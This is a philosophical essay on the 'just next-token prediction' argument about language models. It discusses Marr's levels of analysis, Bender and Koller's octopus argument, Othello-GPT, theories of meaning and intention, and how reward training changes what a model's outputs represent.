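*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) calls this kind of inference the redescription fallacy. The fallacy is to argue that a system can't have some capacity because a simpler description of its operations is also true. A piano can produce harmony even though it is a collection of hammers that strike strings. The same reasoning would also show that no brain can think, because a brain is a collection of firing cells.

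Millière and Buckner allow that the argument would work if the critic also showed that such a system cannot carry out the process in question. Computer scientists have proved some limits on what a Transformer can compute before it outputs a token, but these limits concern particular problems, not reasoning in general. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) also explains that a model can solve a larger class of problems if it writes out intermediate steps.

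A model that produces one token at a time can still reproduce any distribution over finite texts, because the chain rule factors every such distribution into next-token probabilities. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that if a program can distinguish a model's next k tokens from real text, the model's next-token loss can be lowered. A fault that is detectable only over a whole paragraph therefore still raises the loss, although training isn't guaranteed to remove it.

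In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) call someone who argues this way a "Just an X" sceptic. Nobody would infer from "Michael Jordan is a basketball player" that he is just a basketball player, or accept that a hundred-dollar bill has no value because it is just dyed linen and cotton. We easily reject these inferences because we already know that Jordan and the bill have other properties. The word "just" is more persuasive when we are unsure what other properties a thing has, but it gives no more evidence that the thing lacks them.

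A more careful sceptic could add the premise that text prediction fully explains everything a model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody knows how to establish this premise, and that it begs the question. If "everything a model does" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has already granted that models understand them. Excluding understanding from the list assumes the sceptic's conclusion that they don't.

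Their second reply is too quick. A sceptic could describe a model's behaviour neutrally, as strings of text that follow other strings, and argue that prediction explains all of it. We would then have no reason to suppose that the model also understands. But the first reply still applies to this version. Even the calibration of base models depends on whether the network can predict its own answers, which the training objective does not guarantee.

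Grzankowski and colleagues argue that the sceptic's reasoning would also imply that a language model doesn't predict tokens, because the computer running it only does arithmetic. They also imagine two models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so this description can't explain why the first model can answer questions about famous pitchers but can't explain how to whisk an egg.

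### Three ways to describe a calculator

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed analysing any information-processing system at three levels. A pocket calculator adding 27 and 35 is an example of such a system.

- At the computational level, we describe what the calculator computes and why. It computes sums, which follow rules such as that the order of the numbers doesn't matter.
- At the algorithmic level, we describe how it represents the numbers and what steps it takes. It might add 7 and 5, write 2, carry 1, and then add 2, 3 and 1 to get 62.
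- At the implementation level, we describe the physical parts that carry out these steps, such as transistors and wires.

A description at one level doesn't specify what happens at the others. Another calculator could add the same numbers in binary, as 11011 + 100011 = 111110, and a third could look up the answer in a table of sums. All three add, even though each is "just switching transistors". Saying that they are "just adding" is also accurate, but it doesn't distinguish a calculator that carries digits from one that uses a table. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) argue that an account of the algorithm explains something that an account of the hardware does not.

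Critics of language models call them "just matrix multiplication" or "just next-token prediction". The first phrase describes the implementation, and the second describes the computational task. Neither specifies the algorithm, which is where any reasoning a model does would belong. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, compares the second phrase to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain the shape of its drainage system. Describing the task is still useful, since McCoy and colleagues used that description to predict which errors GPT-4 would make.

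Marr's levels don't show that models reason, either. A calculator could look up every answer in a large enough table without doing any arithmetic, and in 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up stored replies. Language models produce text that is absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount, so they are not literally lookup tables. But they could still rely on shortcuts that work only for familiar problems.

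One argument is that the task rules out shortcuts. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a new question, and argues that a model would have to reason about physics at least as well as the professor to predict the answer. This is plausible for a model that predicts such answers accurately. But new answers by physicists make up a tiny share of a corpus, so a model can have a low average loss and still predict them badly.

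### The comparison with evolution

Scott Alexander's blog post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) compares next-token training to evolution. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a mathematics problem isn't thinking about reproduction. Similarly, training selected a network for its predictions, but the network need not work by looking up token frequencies.

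His example is deciding where to break a line of text, which really is a token-prediction task. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude represents features of the task, such as the position in the line, along helical curves in a six-dimensional space. Claude compares these features by what amounts to rotating the curves. The loss rewarded correct line breaks but did not specify this method.

Alexander concedes that the analogy mixes two levels. Evolution produced the brain's learning algorithms, so it corresponds to the AI company, which designs a model's training to make a profit. Next-token prediction corresponds to the learning a person does during their life. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain learns by constantly predicting what it will sense next. This comparison is closer, but it depends on how much of human learning the theory explains, and Alexander calls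 the match close but not exact.

Alexander's analogy also supports less than he concludes from it. Evolution produced oak trees as well as mathematicians, so being shaped by an optimisation process is no evidence that something thinks. Alexander says that the processes inside both people and AIs look like "good, normal thinking", but only evidence about those processes could show this.

A better sceptical argument starts from another difference between the two cases. An animal that mistakes a tiger for a bush may die, because its survival depends on what it does in the world, whereas a base model's loss depends only on text.

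### Learning from form alone

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. Their argument covers any system trained only to predict strings, in whatever order, so it would apply equally to a masked diffusion model and a next-token predictor.

They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve with an expression, and it concerns something outside language, such as getting someone to open a window. Meaning is then a set of pairs

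M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. A text corpus contains only the first member of each pair, so Bender and Koller conclude that it doesn't provide enough information to learn the relation.

"Climbing towards NLU" illustrates this with an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands. The octopus has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict how B, on one island, replies to A, on the other. Then it cuts the cable and takes B's place. It manages small talk, and when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can answer "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say such things. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" to any object.

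The argument combines a definition of meaning with a prediction that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. In 2019, GPT-2 did fail, replying to the bear emergency with "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's assistants handle far harder practical requests. Piper, for example, describes Claude finding a screenshot of an error message on her computer and fixing the fault that had crashed her game. But the success of these assistants doesn't refute the argument about text alone, because developers also train them on images and on feedback about their answers, and Bender and Koller accept that a system might learn meaning from such additional data.

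The definition is harder to test. Bender and Koller imagine a model that is trained on separate English and French texts, with no paired translations, and learns to translate as well as models trained on pairs. They suggest that this might show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding, rather than that their view is wrong. If they can make the same reply about any task, no behaviour could count against the definition.

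Others reject the definition. Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) argue in *The Singleton Fallacy* that there are many kinds of meaning and understanding, and that language models acquire one of them, knowledge of the structure of language. Piantadosi and Hill, whose work Millière and Buckner review, propose that a word's meaning comes largely from its relations to other concepts. For example, "perpetual motion machine" has a meaning although no such machine exists, and text contains a lot of information about how it relates to "energy" and "friction". However, it is unclear whether statistical relations between words are the kind of relation that gives words meaning.

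### Meaning and intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, offer a different argument, with two premises:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions.
2. Language models do not have these intentions.

The main example for the first premise is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". Suppose Sita says this after mistaking a cricket bat in the window for the animal, while everyone else can see what it is. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention seems to determine what "bat" meant. If a language model outputs the same sentence without any intention, there is no fact about which kind of bat the word means.

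One reply is that words can refer without such an intention. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that a person who knows nothing true about the mathematician Peano can still refer to him, because she learned the name from people who use it for him. A model's words might get their reference from its training text in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name also requires an intention to use it for the same person. For example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor.

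Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a chatbot's answers are still useful because readers give them an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them. Readers can gain knowledge this way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion is narrower than statement 5 in the "just" argument, because a system whose words have no literal meaning could still work out correct answers.

### What evidence from inside a network can settle

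Some premises in these arguments are claims about how networks work, and experiments could refute them. Others are claims about what counts as "meaning" or "reasoning".

| Premise | Can evidence about internal mechanisms bear on it? |
|---|---|
| A model only matches stored patterns and never applies a general rule | Yes |
| A system trained only on strings learns nothing about what lies behind them | Yes |
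| A model has no internal states that work like intentions | Partly, since experiments can show that a state guides the words but not what the state is about |
| Meaning links words to communicative intents | No, because this is a definition |
| Words have meaning only if the speaker has intentions | No, because this is a claim about meaning in general |

The best-known evidence on the second premise comes from Othello-GPT, a small Transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different piece on one square, the network chose moves that were legal on the altered board. It had therefore learned something about the game itself and used it to choose moves. Later work suggests that it relies on many local rules that sometimes conflict, rather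 than on one consistent model of the board.

This result weakens the claim that form contains no information about anything else. But a list of Othello moves determines the board completely, whereas a newspaper article leaves out most of the situation it describes. Bender and Koller could also reply that the network can't connect its internal board to a physical one, just as their octopus couldn't pick out a coconut even with an accurate map of how "coconut", "rope" and "catapult" are related.

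Millière and Buckner describe a Transformer trained to follow chains of variables in simple programs, such as a = 5, b = a, c = b. It first relied on shallow shortcuts but eventually learned a procedure that worked for any variables and values. Language models seem to have a similarly general procedure for syllogisms, though their knowledge of the world can override it when a valid conclusion is false. Whether this is reasoning depends on the definition. Some philosophers say a reasoner must take the premises to justify the conclusion, which requires more than following a general procedure.

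Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise rests partly on claims about mechanisms, one of which is weak. They say a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment. This is true of the vector that enters the network, but the Transformer's layers then adjust it to the context, so "bat" can have different internal vectors in a sentence about caves and in one about cricket.

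On one account, a speaker intends to communicate a thought if that thought explains her words. Researchers can test whether a model's internal patterns explain its words in this way. They found that suppressing Claude's pattern for "rabbit" changed the line it wrote leading up to the rhyme. But such a pattern might represent only the word, not the animal.

They also make an argument that no such experiment can test. A community could write exactly the same texts as English speakers but mean something entirely different by them. Training on either community's texts would produce the same network, so nothing inside the network can determine which meanings are correct. Philosophers who think that reference depends on a word's history can accept this, because the two languages have different histories. The disagreement is then about what determines meaning for any speaker.

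### When reward training replaces prediction

Another objection to the "just" argument is that its first premise is out of date. If Anyone Builds It points out that developers trained early models such as GPT-2 only to match text, but now also use reinforcement learning. To illustrate the difference, Piper gave GPT-2 the words "who was the president in 1880". It continued the sentence with invented details about a president, whereas a modern assistant would answer the question.

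A commenter on Piper's article replied that models are next-token predictors at every stage, because later training only shifts the probabilities. This is right about the form of the output. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) explains that each call to a model still returns a distribution over next tokens. This remains true when a program treats the model's output as a command, runs it and returns the result to the model.

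But after reward training, the probabilities no longer estimate what text comes next. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of a dirty joke whose most likely last word is a swear word. Suppose people end the joke with that word 80% of the time, and reward training has reduced the model's probability for it to 1%. The reward may favour this low probability, but it is a very poor prediction of what people write. Its average loss is at least 3.69 nats, compared with 0.50 for a model that gives the word 80%.

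The assistant writes whatever the program samples from the model, so there is no independent text against which to check a prediction of what the assistant will write. If this counts as prediction, then any program that chooses words at random from a list of probabilities is also a predictor.

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that later training changes what a model is for. Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy when its makers began to adapt it for children. WD-40 is made to displace water, and although many people also use it as a lubricant, its maker has hardly changed it for that purpose. Language models are more like Play-Doh, because developers optimise them to answer questions and give advice.

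This objection corrects the first premise but doesn't address the main flaw in the argument. A sceptic could say instead that models are "just" producing text that earns a high reward, and the conclusion still wouldn't follow. The reply to the sceptic doesn't depend on reward training either, since base models also plan some of their words in advance. Piper goes too far when she attributes almost all the intelligent behaviour of AIs to what developers do after pretraining.

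Reward training matters more to the dispute about meaning. Bender and Koller give the example of a model trained on Java programs without ever seeing what the programs do when they run. If developers reward a model for code that passes tests, its training does depend on what the programs do. Mollo and Millière, whom Millière and Buckner cite, similarly argue that when people prefer accurate answers, training favours internal states that help the model describe the world correctly, which could give those states the function of representing the world. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that models learn only to predict tokens "from start to finish" is therefore wrong about current assistants, but their premise that meaning requires intentions doesn't depend on how a model is trained.
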